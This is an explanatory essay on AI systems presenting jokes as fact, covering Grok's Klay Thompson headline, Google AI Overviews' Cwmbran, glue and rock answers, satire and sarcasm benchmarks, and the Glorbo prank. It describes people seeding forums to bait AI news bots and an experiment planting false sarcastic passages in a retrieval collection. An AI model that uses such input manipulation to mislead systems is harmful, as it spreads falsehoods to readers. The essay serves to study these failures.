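In basketball, a brick is a bad miss. Downer (2024), in *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab*, describes it as a shot that hits the rim and doesn't go in. The term is well known, and Merriam-Webster's *Brick* includes the basketball sense among its definitions for children. The fans' joke takes the word literally. A fan posts that they are OK but that bricks have vandalised their house. They say that their hands were shaking, the sheriff came quickly and a window is gone. When the police ask who did it, the fan names whichever player has just had a terrible shooting night.

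"Copypasta" is internet slang for a block of text that people copy and repost. Know Your Meme's *"My House Was Vandalized By Bricks" Copypasta* traces this one to March 2022, when somebody posted a version about Russell Westbrook that received 24 likes in two years. Other fans swapped in new names and cities, so that Jayson Tatum broke a window in Boston, Killian Hayes in Detroit and Tobias Harris in Philadelphia. In April 2023 a version about two Memphis players reached 43,000 likes. After the Sacramento game, the same account posted one about Thompson that gained more than 44,000 likes in less than a day, and many other people posted their own copies. Unlike some other jokes, these were not meant to fool a machine.

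The posts left out nearly everything an insider would use to understand them. They didn't mention basketball or the ten missed shots, or say that the text was a template fans post whenever a famous player shoots badly. Axelrod (2024), who covered the story for the sports-media site Awful Announcing, reports that the posts apparently came from a Los Angeles Lakers fan account, and a Lakers fan has an obvious reason to enjoy a Warriors defeat. Anyone who looked back through the account's posts would also have found its owner claiming, the previous April, that other basketball players had broken a window.

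### What Grok wrote

X had begun testing Grok's news summaries earlier that month. Gizmodo's *The Most Embarrassing Blunders From Elon Musk’s Attempt at AI-Generated News* explains that the summaries replaced the trending section for paying users, and that Grok used the latest posts to write a headline and one paragraph on each piece of breaking news. Its headline for the Thompson story was "Klay Thompson Accused in Bizarre Brick-Vandalism Spree". The story was fifth on the trending list when Engadget's *X’s AI bot is so dumb it can’t tell the difference* (2024) reported on it.

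The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) says that Grok made up numerous details, including the broken windows, the investigation, the shock and the lack of injuries. These details were all false, but Grok probably didn't make most of them up, since they match the copied post almost line by line.

| Grok's news item | The most popular copy of the post |
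|---|---|
| People have accused Thompson | The poster names Thompson to the police |
| Bricks shattered windows | The poster's window is gone |
| Authorities are investigating | The sheriff responds and the police ask who did it |
| The community is shaken | The poster's hands were shaking |
| Nobody reported injuries | The poster begins by saying they are OK |
| Several people reported damage to multiple houses | One person reports damage to one house |
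| It happened in Sacramento | No city |
| Thompson has not issued a statement | Nothing |
| The motive is unclear | Nothing |

The match between shaking hands and a shaken community may be a coincidence, but the other matches are hard to explain that way. Grok seems to have treated the post as testimony and rewritten it in the style of a crime report. It added the number of victims, the city, the lack of a statement from Thompson and the unclear motive. The sentence about the statement was true in a way, since Newsday reports that Thompson didn't speak to the media after the game.

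The item also uses careful wording, such as "has been accused" and "claims", as a newspaper would before a trial. This leaves open whether Thompson did it, but nobody had accused him. On the three questions, Grok's report was cautious about whether the claim was true and right that many people were making it, but wrong to treat them as serious.

### Why copies look like witnesses

If several strangers separately report the same crime, each report makes it more likely that the crime happened. Suppose a report is ten times as likely if the crime happened as if it didn't. Six independent reports then multiply the odds by a million, which is enough to make a very unlikely event believable. Six hundred copies of one report multiply the odds by ten at most, because the people who copied it added no observations of their own.

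The brick posts were very weak evidence that Thompson had vandalized houses. Fans post the same text after a bad shooting night whether or not anyone's windows have been broken, so a post is about as likely to appear either way and barely changes the odds of vandalism. More copies would not help. The posts were excellent evidence that Thompson had played badly, which is what fans meant by them.

The posts' identical wording should have been a warning. Real victims of a vandalism spree would give different times and mention different rooms, and some would not say whether the sheriff came promptly. But a reader who sees only the summary, "several individuals reported their houses being damaged", can't tell that they all used the same words.

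In late April 2024, X had a help page saying that it limited the visibility of copypasta, partly because people could use duplicate posts to manipulate its trends. Search Engine Journal's *Twitter Clarifies Duplicate Content Policy*, written before the site was renamed, reports that the policy covered near-identical posts from multiple accounts and made them ineligible for amplification in trends. The policy exempted copied text that people combined with their own comments, so some of the brick posts may have been within the rules. X therefore had a policy against treating copies as a sign of public interest, but its news feature apparently treated the copied brick posts as reports from real victims.

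The item carried a small-print warning that Grok could make mistakes and that readers should verify its outputs. According to Engadget, basketball fans responded by sarcastically verifying the story. One comment collected by Sportskeeda claimed that Thompson had been breaking roofs in Nigeria. Other people pointed out the error, but Downer found the item still up late the next morning. The sarcastic confirmations could have made things worse, because they were also posts about Thompson and bricks. There is no sign that Grok used them, though nothing about the feature would obviously have stopped it.

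### Slang, context or the design of the feature

Most accounts attribute the error to slang. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1183* (2025), for example, says that Grok reportedly misinterpreted posts about Thompson "shooting bricks". Grok certainly took the bricks literally, but the basketball sense is common enough that it probably appeared many times in the internet text Grok was trained on. Even someone who had never heard the slang could have doubted that Thompson attacked houses across Sacramento on the night of a game, and Grok's own headline called the spree bizarre.

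Grok had also treated jokes as fact when they contained no slang to misunderstand. During the solar eclipse eight days earlier, X users joked about the sun disappearing, and Grok produced the headline "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok Creates Bizarre Fake News About the Solar Eclipse*. The Decoder describes another case, in which Grok treated as true a joke that New York's mayor was sending thousands of police into the subway to shoot an earthquake before it could happen again.

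Missing context about the game is a more plausible cause. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) point out in *Who's Laughing Now?*, a survey of research on computers and humour, that jokes often depend on what is left unsaid. This is a problem for retrieval, which usually finds text by its similarity in meaning to the query. A search for posts like the brick post would mostly find other posts about bricks, windows and sheriffs. The fact that explains them, that Thompson took ten shots and scored no points, has little in common with them apart from his name.

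Thompson's missed shots were easy to look up. Basketball Reference's play-by-play record, *Play-In Game* (2024), lists a Thompson miss from 15 feet just over a minute into the game. But Grok was not supposed to look at outside reports. About two weeks after the incident, Musk told Big Technology, for its article *Elon Musk’s Plan For AI News*, that Grok would not read the text of articles and would rely solely on posts.

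Grok may have had information about the game, since X was presumably full of posts about it that night. The item called Thompson an NBA star, a detail that could have come from Grok's training data, and placed the attacks in Sacramento, which the most popular copy didn't mention. The city may have come from other copies that named it. If it came from posts about the game, Grok had the context it needed and didn't use it.

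The evidence best supports the third explanation, that X had built a summariser that treated a high volume of posts as news. Musk said that Grok sometimes analysed tens of thousands of posts for one summary, and Igor Babuschkin of xAI said the aim was to understand the news "purely from what is posted on X". The feature had Grok write up popular topics as news, which works only if something newsworthy has happened. A news story about vandalism usually has a suspect, some damage, a police investigation and a motive, so Grok supplied them, and when the posts gave no motive, it wrote that the motive was unclear.

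This explanation also covers the eclipse and the earthquake, as well as errors that didn't involve jokes. Earlier that April Grok had produced a headline saying that Iran had attacked Tel Aviv with heavy missiles. No attack had taken place, and The Decoder thinks the headline was based on users' speculation about one. In each case many people were posting about something, and Grok reported that it had happened. In 2025 Columbia Journalism Review was still describing the summaries as based on popular posts, and said they captured public sentiment effectively but also produced false stories.

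This is an inference from a handful of errors and from what Musk and Babuschkin said afterwards. The public record doesn't include the instructions Grok received or the posts it summarised. Giving the same model the same posts and asking what the people posting them meant could have separated the causes. If it had explained the joke, that would have ruled out ignorance of the slang. Nobody seems to have published such a test of the April 2024 version. Testing a newer model would prove little, because Know Your Meme and others have since explained the Thompson joke in detail, and the model may repeat their explanation.

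The right fix depends on the cause. Teaching Grok more slang might have prevented the brick story but few other errors. Counting identical posts once would have left only one supposed victim, a Lakers fan, but it wouldn't have helped with the eclipse if people were making up their own jokes. Asking the model to decide, before it writes anything, whether people are reporting an event, joking or guessing would address all of these cases, if it can tell the difference.

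### Explaining satire from Australia and America

The best recent evidence on whether models can make that judgment comes from satirical news. In October 2026, *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* reported a test on 500 articles from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian site, and 500 from The Onion, its American counterpart. For each article, a model could run up to four web searches and had to explain the satire and name its target, the real event, person or habit it mocked.

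The researchers tested four small open-weight models on both outlets. They also tested two frontier models from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 Betoota articles. Gemini 3 Flash scored each target and explanation from 1 to 5. It also judged whether each model correctly identified the type of narrator, such as a "naif" who doesn't notice that anything is wrong or a "madman" who overreacts to something trivial. The scores below are for the prompt that asked about the narrator.

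| Model | Target, Betoota | Target, Onion | Explanation, Betoota | Explanation, Onion | Narrator type correct, Betoota | Narrator type correct, Onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.93 | 1.96 | 2.46 | 2.38 | 29% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.97 | 2.14 | 3.02 | 3.02 | 25% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.14 | 2.28 | 3.06 | 3.09 | 35% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.97 | 2.33 | 3.57 | 3.80 | 46% | 74% |
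| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.14 | not tested | 5.00 | not tested | 95% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.54 | not tested | 5.00 | not tested | 98% | not tested |

About half of the targets the small models named received the lowest score, often because the model repeated the article's inventions as fact, much as Grok had done. The Onion ran a story about a man disappointed to reach the bottom of an ice cream carton just as he was hitting his stride. One small model named a local man called Billy Crenshaw and his ice cream as the target, but the joke was about applying the language of sport to overeating. Another answer gave a fictional girlfriend from a Betoota article an Instagram following and a career in recruitment. That answer's explanation of the satire still scored 5 out of 5, so a model can explain satire well while treating its fictional characters as real.

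The two GPT-5.6 models did far better, and they mostly answered without searching. They didn't need the narrator prompt, since they scored 4.91 and 4.98 when simply asked for an explanation. The prompt did help the small models, but probably not because of the literary theory behind it. When the researchers kept its four steps but removed the references to narrators, explanations improved even more in seven of eight comparisons.

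It is harder to tell whether local knowledge mattered. All four small models identified the narrator more accurately in The Onion than in Betoota, by 8 to 28 percentage points. They were also slightly better at naming The Onion's targets, but their explanations were about equally good for both outlets, except for Llama's. The narrator scores are not very reliable. Llama and Qwen2.5 called most narrators in both outlets naifs, and Mistral called most of them madmen, so the models were largely repeating one answer. The three people who checked a sample of the scores also agreed poorly with each other on this measure. Because the study used only one outlet per country, a difference in house style could be mistaken for a difference in local knowledge. The frontier models were not tested on The Onion, so the study can't show whether Australian satire is harder for them than American satire. They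 did well on Betoota, so they evidently had enough local knowledge or could infer enough from the articles. Gemini may have scored some of their answers too generously, because it had no reference answers for checking claims about Australian events.

A more important limit for the brick case is that both prompts told the models they were analysing satire, so the models had to explain jokes but never had to notice one. Grok had unlabelled posts and a request for news. The GPT-5.6 results make it likely that a current model could explain the brick joke if asked, but they don't show that it would notice the joke while summarising thousands of posts.

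### Sarcasm, and jokes by people who believe them

*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to noticing sarcasm. People labelled 690 remarks from television dialogue as one of seven kinds of sarcasm or as not sarcastic, and five models then tried to choose the same labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best accuracy, 57.1 per cent, when it reasoned step by step. On a measure that gives rare kinds of sarcasm the same weight as common ones, Gemini 2.5 scored highest among the models, with 0.37 out of 1. A trained person who labelled the remarks separately scored 0.67. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

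The results for deadpan sarcasm are the most relevant to shared jokes, which people usually tell with a straight face. When Claude reasoned step by step, it recognised 33 per cent of deadpan remarks and correctly treated 91 per cent of sincere ones as sincere. When prompted instead to compare the emotion in the remark with the emotion in the situation, it recognised 50 per cent of the deadpan remarks, close to the human figure of 55, but treated only 66 per cent of the sincere ones as sincere. A news summariser that changed in the same way would catch more brick jokes but also dismiss more real reports of broken windows. Models also used "deadpan" as a fallback when they were unsure, which suggests that some of their correct answers were lucky.

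People can also joke about things they believe. In *Deceptive Humor*, Reddy, Biradar and Saumya (2025) used GPT-4o to write 9,000 humorous comments in English and four Indian languages, based on false claims from Indian fact-checking sites. In one example, based on the false claim that China spread COVID as a bioweapon, the joke is that the virus is the only Chinese product that lasts. Someone could post that comment because they believe the claim or just because they like jokes about cheap Chinese products.

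The study's best model for rating how satirical a comment was on a three-level scale was right 39 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the language, while random guessing would score 33. For choosing among five types of humour, the range was 26 to 35 per cent, against 20 for guessing. The scores are low partly because the models learned from a machine's labels but were tested against people's, and the two sets agreed only modestly on the test comments. Even a model that had learned the machine's labels perfectly would have lost marks.

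The benchmark also doesn't cover whether the person joking believes the claim behind the joke. Recognising the humour would have been enough for the brick posts, since no fan thought Thompson had broken a window. But a model could correctly label the COVID comment a joke and still leave a reader unaware that the claim behind it is false, or that some people sharing it may believe it.

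## Google's AI Overviews and the Cwmbran roundabout record

Ben Black runs Cwmbran Life, a community news site for a town in south Wales, and for years he published a made-up story there every April Fools' Day. On 1 April 2025, he searched for some of his old ones, and Google's AI Overview stated that Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. Black had invented that record in 2020 and labelled it as a joke the same afternoon, according to the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'* (2025).

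Grok wrote up the brick posts within hours, before anyone had explained them. Google's AI Overviews repeated the Cwmbran story five years after it was published. Its author had corrected it by then, but the correction was on one web page, and other sites had copied the story without it.

### How the story lost its cues

Cwmbran Life (2020) announced that Guinness World Records had accepted the town's roundabouts as a record. A resident called Brian Dougal had supposedly noticed that the title belonged to Milton Keynes, an English town with 130 roundabouts in 89 square kilometres, or 1.46 per square kilometre. Cwmbran had 33 in 12 square kilometres, or 2.75 per square kilometre. The division is correct, but Black told the BBC that he made the number up.

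Most of the cues were in the rest of the story. Dougal came from The Circle, his head was spinning when he opened the letter from Guinness, and he planned to ask Goldie Lookin' Chain, a comic rap group from nearby Newport, to mention the record in a song. His proposed verse rhymes "kilometre" with "closer". His name looks like a joke too, since Brian the snail and Dougal the dog are characters in *The Magic Roundabout*, a children's television series that many British adults grew up with. Regular readers also knew about the tradition. A year earlier, Cwmbran Life (2019) had promised a Hollywood-style sign with 45-foot letters on the hill above the town, and The Guardian included it in a round-up of funny stories.

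Without those details, the claim isn't obviously absurd. Guinness World Records has an entry for *Most roundabouts in a roundabout*, held since 1973 by a junction in Hemel Hempstead where six small roundabouts surround a large one. Odd local news is also often true. In Cwmbran Life's listing for that week, the record appears near stories about a family who built a beach on their drive and a man who ran a marathon around his housing estate.

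The first known copy, Hooper's *Welsh town captured Guinness record for traffic roundabouts* (2020), appeared the same day. Hooper rewrote the story for the American news agency UPI and cut the verse, the spinning head and The Circle. The article's time stamp is 10:52 a.m. If that was US Eastern time, it was nearly four in the afternoon in Wales, so Black may already have added his label. Other sites then carried the story, including AOL, in *This Welsh town reportedly has the world's highest concentration of roundabouts* (2020), and ArcaMax, which ran a syndicated copy of the UPI article (2020).

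| Version | Date on the story | Origin named | What was left of the joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cwmbran Life | 1 April 2020 | Its own site | Everything, plus the author's label from that afternoon |
| UPI | 1 April 2020 | Cwmbran Life | The resident's name and one quote about getting dizzy |
| UPI's story on ArcaMax | 2020 | Cwmbran Life | The same |
| AOL | 2 April 2020 | None | The same |
| Google's answer | Not reported | Not reported | Nothing, as far as the BBC describes it |

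None of these steps looks reckless, since a news agency normally cuts song lyrics and a syndication site may well drop a dateline. But AOL's readers saw neither the date, which was the best cue left in UPI's version, nor the name of the site, which was the only thing that could have led them back to Black's label. They still had the name Brian Dougal, but apparently none of the editors had recognised that it combined the names of a snail and a dog from The Magic Roundabout.

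The wording of the claim also became more cautious as it spread. In Black's story, Guinness had confirmed the record by letter. In the text of UPI's version, a man said he had contacted Guinness, and in AOL's headline the town "reportedly" had the record. Editors presumably added such wording because they hadn't checked the claim. This caution made the story sound more like journalism, as "has been accused" did for Grok's report on Klay Thompson.

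The BBC's description of the AI answer uses the same word, "reportedly", and the phrase "highest concentration of roundabouts", which appears in AOL's headline but not in Black's original. That suggests Google's system used a copy, although Google's model or the BBC's caption writer could have arrived at the phrase independently. The source matters because a label on the original cannot correct an answer drawn from a copy. A driving-lessons website that also repeated the story appeared just beneath the AI answer in Black's screenshot.

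Accounts differ on when Black labelled the story. The BBC, which interviewed him, says it was the same afternoon. TechSpot (2025) says it was a day later, and Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool’s Joke As True* says he updated the article after finding the AI answer in 2025. The site's listing supports a date in 2020, because it shows a second date beside the story, 18 April 2020, which is apparently when it was last edited. The listing still has the original headline, which doesn't mention April Fools' Day, so a search system that used only titles would have missed the label even on Black's own site.

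Black told the BBC that a larger national news website had picked up the story the next day without permission, and that it was still online despite his efforts to have it removed. The BBC doesn't name the site. Silicon UK found a version on Yahoo News UK in 2025, and reported that UPI seemed to have taken down its own article, which would not have removed the syndicated copies.

TechSpot suggests that models probably treat The Onion differently from real news, whereas Cwmbran Life is a real news site. This seems right, and it applies to most April Fools' stories. Readers trust a newspaper that is reliable the rest of the year, but they know to suspend that trust on April 1. A system that scores websites for reliability would give the joke a high score for the same reason it should give one to the site's marathon story.

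Someone who searched for Welsh roads and read the answer would gain a harmless false belief about roundabouts. They would also miss the more interesting fact that Black, a local journalist, used to make up a story every year and his neighbours enjoyed it. Black told the BBC that the experience had put him off and that he would not publish a fake story again.

### Glue on pizza and a rock a day

Google had already faced this problem soon after it launched AI Overviews in the United States on 14 May 2024. Within days, people were sharing answers that recommended adding glue to pizza and eating rocks as part of a healthy diet. Both recommendations began as jokes, but they reached Google's answers in different ways.

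Gruber (2024) recorded that when Google was asked how many rocks to eat, it replied that geologists at UC Berkeley recommended at least one small rock per day for the minerals and vitamins. It added that "some say" eating pebbles regularly is a bad idea because they can get stuck in the large intestine. *Google's AI search setback*, in Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, confirmed that the feature was recommending one to three rocks a day.

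The Berkeley geologists in Google's answer came from an article in The Onion. In the article, a Dr Joseph Granger recommends a serving of gravel with a meal, classes a five-pound cobblestone as medium-sized, and suggests hiding rocks in peanut butter or ice cream for people who dislike the taste. The article also says that several overzealous Americans have gone to hospital after trying to eat boulders. Google's answer repeated the claims about geologists and minerals but omitted the suggestion about ice cream. Its warning about pebbles made the answer worse in one respect, because it presented a joke as a question on which experts disagree.

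Google's system had found the article on the website of ResFrac, a company that makes software for geologists and engineers. ResFrac had reposted the opening paragraph in 2021, with a link to the rest, because the photograph in The Onion showed one of its advisers, whom its staff and customers would have recognised. The company didn't explicitly label its post, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), as satire until May 2024, when it added a note welcoming its "AI visitors". A reader who followed the link would have reached The Onion, but the text alone appeared to be advice about rocks from a company with expertise in them.

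Google's answer recommended adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce for tackiness. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced this advice to an 11-year-old comment on Reddit, a discussion site, by a user of that name in a thread about cheese sliding off pizza. The commenter also said that the glue would add "a little unique flavor" and that he preferred Elmer's school glue, as quoted in The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*. Google's answer kept "non-toxic", the one word in the joke that sounds like responsible advice, but left out the username and the lines about flavor and Elmer's, which were strong cues that the comment was a joke.

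The same thread also had the right answer. Futurism points out that the top comment was "Too much sauce, bro". A person reading the page would have seen that reply first and taken the glue comment as a joke. Google's system used the glue comment without the rest of the thread, so the votes and replies that Reddit users ordinarily use to judge which comments to take seriously had no effect.

### What Google said and changed

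Google published its explanation, *AI Overviews*, about two weeks after the launch. It says the feature doesn't generally make things up, because Google built it to show only information that top search results support. Its errors usually come from misreading the query, misreading the language on a page, or having little good material to work with. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and hardly any web pages discussed the question seriously. Google calls this a "data void". A satirical article was one of the few pages that addressed the question, and the AI Overview linked to it "faithfully".

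This reasonably explains the advice to eat rocks, and questions like "How do jackalopes breed?" raise the same problem. But it doesn't explain the advice to put glue on pizza. Many people have sincerely wanted to know why cheese slides off a pizza, and the thread had a serious answer as well as the glue comment. The system recommended the glue, which no cook would have chosen. Google said only that forums are often a good source of first-hand information and sometimes contain sarcastic or "troll-y" posts.

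Google made more than a dozen changes and listed several of them. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions so that they would no longer get an AI answer, and limited the use of satire and humour. It also restricted the use of users' posts in answers where they could mislead, stopped showing AI answers for some kinds of question where they hadn't been helpful, and tightened the rules for health questions. Google said that fewer than one in seven million distinct queries with an AI Overview had produced a content policy violation. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, so it would not include a false but inoffensive claim about roundabouts.

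These changes would have dealt with the rocks answer and probably the glue answer, but they were poorly suited to the Cwmbran story. A question about roundabouts in Wales isn't nonsensical, and the copies were on news sites rather than forums. A satire filter can only exclude pages it recognises as satire, and AOL's version contained almost nothing that identified it as such. Less than a year after the changes, Google's answer to Black's search presented the story as fact. When the BBC asked, Google said it was looking into the matter.

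More recent evidence on AI Overviews mostly concerns general accuracy. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that an analysis by the AI start-up Oumi, commissioned by The New York Times, found the answers accurate about 90 per cent of the time. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, so a ten per cent error rate could mean tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, although not every search produces an AI answer. That average is weak evidence of how well AI Overviews handle jokes, which make up a tiny share of searches and are much harder than questions about opening hours. In June 2026, at least two years after the changes, AI Overviews were still presenting creatures from the SCP Foundation's fiction as real.

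### Fake screenshots and a new running joke

Some of the most alarming AI Overviews answers shared in May 2024 were fakes. Google said there were very many of these, including advice about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant, and that it had never shown those answers. One fake screenshot showed Google suggesting a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression. Quartz listed it among the feature's dangerous responses. The New York Times repeated it and issued a correction on 24 May, which appears in a copy of the article at the AI Incident Database (2024).

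Reporters covering an AI system that couldn't tell a joke from a fact had themselves treated a fabricated screenshot as fact. Their mistake is easy to understand, because a fake screenshot looks just like a real one and the real ones were already ridiculous. Platformer argued that the real problem was that almost any screenshot seemed plausible once Google was recommending that people eat a rock a day. Poe's law describes the same difficulty in telling parodies of creationism from sincere statements of it.

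The genuine mistakes also became jokes. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that most people who ask an AI how many rocks to eat already know the answer and want something funny to show other people. They are disappointed if the developer has fixed the answer and the AI advises against eating any. In Sarkar's terms, the advice to eat rocks lacks superficial correctness, which people need when they are seeking advice, but has "discursive" correctness, which they want when they are looking for something to talk about.

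The joke needs a victim. Sarkar argues that everyone who shares the screenshot imagines a naive user who might really eat the rock, although nobody in the conversation is that user or expects to meet one. As in a tall tale, there are insiders and an outsider, but here the insiders have made the outsider up. The essay also suggests that they see a little of themselves in this person, since otherwise the joke would just be cruel.

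Sarkar offers an interpretation and doesn't count how many people asked in earnest. The interpretation is convincing for the question about eating rocks, because Google's search data show that almost nobody was asking it before the screenshots. It is less convincing for the glue answer, because the first person to get it may have had a real problem with cheese sliding off their pizza. Not all the "stupid" answers in Sarkar's collection are wrong. When someone asked how to become a saint, the AI told them to die and then wait at least five years, which is roughly the Catholic Church's rule.

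Sarkar concludes that researchers should stop using such answers as examples of AI failure, because they trivialise serious failures. That goes too far, because a person's reason for asking doesn't change how the system arrived at its answer. The rock question showed, more clearly than a sensible question would have, that Google's system could take satire for advice. But Sarkar rightly says that subtler mistakes, which readers without the relevant background cannot spot, are more likely to mislead somebody, and leaves them for later work. The Cwmbran record is one of these mistakes, since people don't share screenshots about roundabout density for a laugh and a reader in Scotland has no reason to doubt the claim.

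The running joke also produced new web pages that search systems could find. One page that Sarkar quotes is presented as a definitive guide to eating rocks and gives the right number as zero. People mocking the error had begun to fill the data void with correct answers. Coverage of the glue error had the opposite effect. According to Roytburg (2024), *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, The Verge found in June 2024 that Google was again recommending glue when asked how much to put on a pizza, this time citing a Business Insider article about the original error. Fortune's own reporters tried similar searches and got no AI answer, so Google may have switched off AI answers for them by then.

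Printed explanations of jokes like drop bears ought to help a model, but an article about a mistake has to repeat the mistake. A system that retrieves the whole article also gets the explanation, but one that picks out the passage that best matches "how much glue" may get only the recipe. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes a later version of the game, in which users found the feature giving wrong definitions and inventing phrases.

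### Sarcastic passages in a controlled test

Google doesn't publish what its system retrieved for each answer, so the causes of these errors remain partly guesswork. In *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Talamadupula and colleagues (2024) built a similar system and added sarcastic text to it. The models they tested are now very old, but the design separates the retriever's choice of passages from the language model's reading of them, two stages that news reports treat as one.

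The researchers started with Natural Questions, a set of questions with known answers, along with 21 million Wikipedia passages to search. For each test question, they took the 200 passages that a retriever ranked highest, about 970,000 different passages in all. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B write two sarcastic versions of these passages. One version kept the facts. For the other, the model changed some facts, including the answer to the question if the passage contained it, before making the text sarcastic.

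The false sarcastic passages that the researchers added made up 4.5 per cent of the collection, but a sarcastic passage was the top result for 9.7 to 16.2 per cent of questions, depending on which of three retrievers they used. They describe this as over-representation by a factor of 2.2 to 3.6.

The comparison with 4.5 per cent is misleading, though. Every planted passage was a rewrite of one that a retriever had already ranked among the best for some test question, while most of the 21 million passages were irrelevant to every test question. The originals were still in the collection, so a retriever that couldn't tell them from the sarcastic rewrites would have put a sarcastic passage first about half the time. The real retrievers did this much less often, so they somewhat favoured the plain versions. The experiment shows that a joke on the right subject can rank first even when jokes are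 rare in the collection as a whole. Black's story had little competition on the density of Cwmbran's roundabouts, so the rarity of April Fools' stories on the rest of the web made no difference.

For the reading stage, the researchers gave ten passages per question to eleven models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Phi-3 and Qwen2 families. They counted a response as correct if it contained the known answer. They also tried an "intent" prompt, in which they asked the model to consider the tone and intention behind each passage and labelled each passage as sarcastic or not. In one version the labels were always correct, and in the other a small classifier predicted them. The table gives average accuracy.

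| Passages given to the model | Ordinary prompt | Intent prompt, correct labels | Intent prompt, predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia text | 44.9% | 45.6% | 45.1% |
| All sarcastic, facts intact | 45.1% | 45.8% | 44.9% |
| False sarcastic passages, as the retriever found them | 41.2% | 42.2% | 42.0% |
| False sarcastic passages, placed just before correct ones | 39.7% | 40.9% | 40.5% |

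On average, the models extracted true facts from sarcastic passages as well as from plain ones. Accuracy fell when the sarcastic passages were also false, by 3.7 points when a retriever chose them and 5.2 when the researchers placed them directly before correct passages. Reichman and colleagues conclude that models often fail to take sarcasm as a sign that a passage may be inaccurate.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because the researchers didn't report how the models did with false passages that were *not* sarcastic. If those passages lowered accuracy by ten points, the models were using the sarcasm quite well, but if they lowered it by five, the models were ignoring it. Sarcasm was also an unreliable sign of falsehood in the test with placed passages, because some of the other sarcastic passages were true.

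The order of passages affected the accuracy of Llama 2 7B, the only model tested for this. With the ordinary prompt, it answered 41.4 per cent of questions correctly when the false passage came just before the correct one, and 45.5 per cent when it came just after. This kind of model seems to give more weight to earlier passages. In a search product, a joke's ranking may therefore matter, as well as whether the system retrieves it.

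The intent prompt helped less than it first appears to. Llama 2 7B gained the most, rising from 41.4 to 45.5 per cent with the false passages first. But it also rose from 45.6 to 49.6 per cent on the original Wikipedia text, which contained no sarcasm, so the false passages lowered its score by about four points with either prompt. Perhaps the longer instructions improved its reading in general. Across all eleven models, correct labels and the intent prompt together narrowed the gap from 5.2 points to 4.7. Some of the Phi-3 and Qwen2 models did slightly worse with the prompt.

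The machine-written sarcasm was also probably too obvious, as the researchers acknowledge. The small classifier correctly separated sarcastic from plain passages 96.9 per cent of the time, but only 66.9 per cent of the time on the real Reddit comments it had learned from. Black's story isn't sarcastic, and AOL's version of it would have given a sarcasm detector almost nothing to detect.

### Rewriting the joke in a neutral tone

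A follow-up by Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), also called *Reading with Intent*, changed the passages instead of the prompt. The researchers trained a model to translate text between emotional tones, such as anger, envy and sarcasm, while keeping the facts the same. They used it to make each passage neutral before four of the earlier models read it, with the intent prompt still in place.

Neutral rewriting of sarcastic passages with true facts raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average. When false passages were included, the average changed by less than half a point, but within that average Llama 2 70B gained about four points and the smaller Llama 2 7B lost between 1.6 and 3.1.

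Rewriting sarcastic text in neutral language can help a model find a true claim in it, but if the claim is false, the rewrite turns a joke into a false report. This is roughly what UPI and AOL did to Black's story when they removed the rap verse and kept the figures, and what Google did with the ice cream. A system that rewrites its sources this way needs to decide whether the writer meant the claim before it removes the wording that would help it decide.

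The best evidence that the Cwmbran record was a joke was on the original page, not in the wording of the copies. UPI's article names Cwmbran Life as its source, and the page there now begins with a note that this was the April Fools' story for 2020. A system that followed the attribution would have found the note and should then have discounted every copy, since none had another source for the record. AOL's version names no source, but searching for the odd name Brian Dougal would probably have been enough to find the original.

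## Glorbo and Angus Steakhouse: jokes written to mislead machines

In July 2023 players of World of Warcraft, an online fantasy game, invented a game feature called Glorbo and praised it on Reddit so that a machine would report it as news. Software also repeated the joke accusing Klay Thompson of breaking windows and Ben Black's joke about roundabouts, but the fans who accused Thompson were writing for other fans, and Black was writing for his neighbours.

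### Glorbo

The prank began with a complaint on 20 July 2023, when a player showed the game's Reddit forum several articles from the gaming site Z League that were based on the forum's own threads. The player guessed that the site was collecting posts automatically. According to Know Your Meme's *Glorbo AI Bait*, Z League then published an article about the player's complaint too.

Later that day a user called kaefer_kriegerin posted that they were thrilled about the arrival of Glorbo. They wrote that the developers had been hinting at it since 1994 in Hearthstone, a card game that, as Kotaku Australia points out, would not exist for another 20 years, and said they wanted "some major bot operated news websites" to cover the story. Other players joined in with inventions of their own. BBC's *Warcraft fans trick AI article bot with Glorbo hoax* lists a mandatory item called Klikclac, a cosy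 island called Zoop and a quest to depose "Quackion, the Aspect of Ducks" (the Aspects in the real game are dragons), among others.

Within two hours, Z League published an article about players' excitement. It didn't explain what Glorbo did, because nobody on Reddit had, but it did report a controversy. PC Gamer's *WoW players spring trap on hapless AI article generators* quotes the Z League article's warnings that Glorbo might be "overpowered" and that some players found the developer, Blizzard, inconsiderate towards "non-Glorbo players". The Z League article also included a balanced paragraph on whether Klikclac was unfair to casual players.

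The article even included the request for bots to cover the story. The passage, reproduced in Platformer's *What should newsrooms do with AI?*, quotes kaefer_kriegerin's wish for an article by a bot-run site as an example of the excitement, then adds that many other players felt the same. Like Grok's report on Thompson, the article presented people joining in a joke as people confirming a fact. The Cwmbran record had lost the signs that it was a joke by the time Google repeated it, but here the plainest sign survived into the published article, where any human reader could see it.

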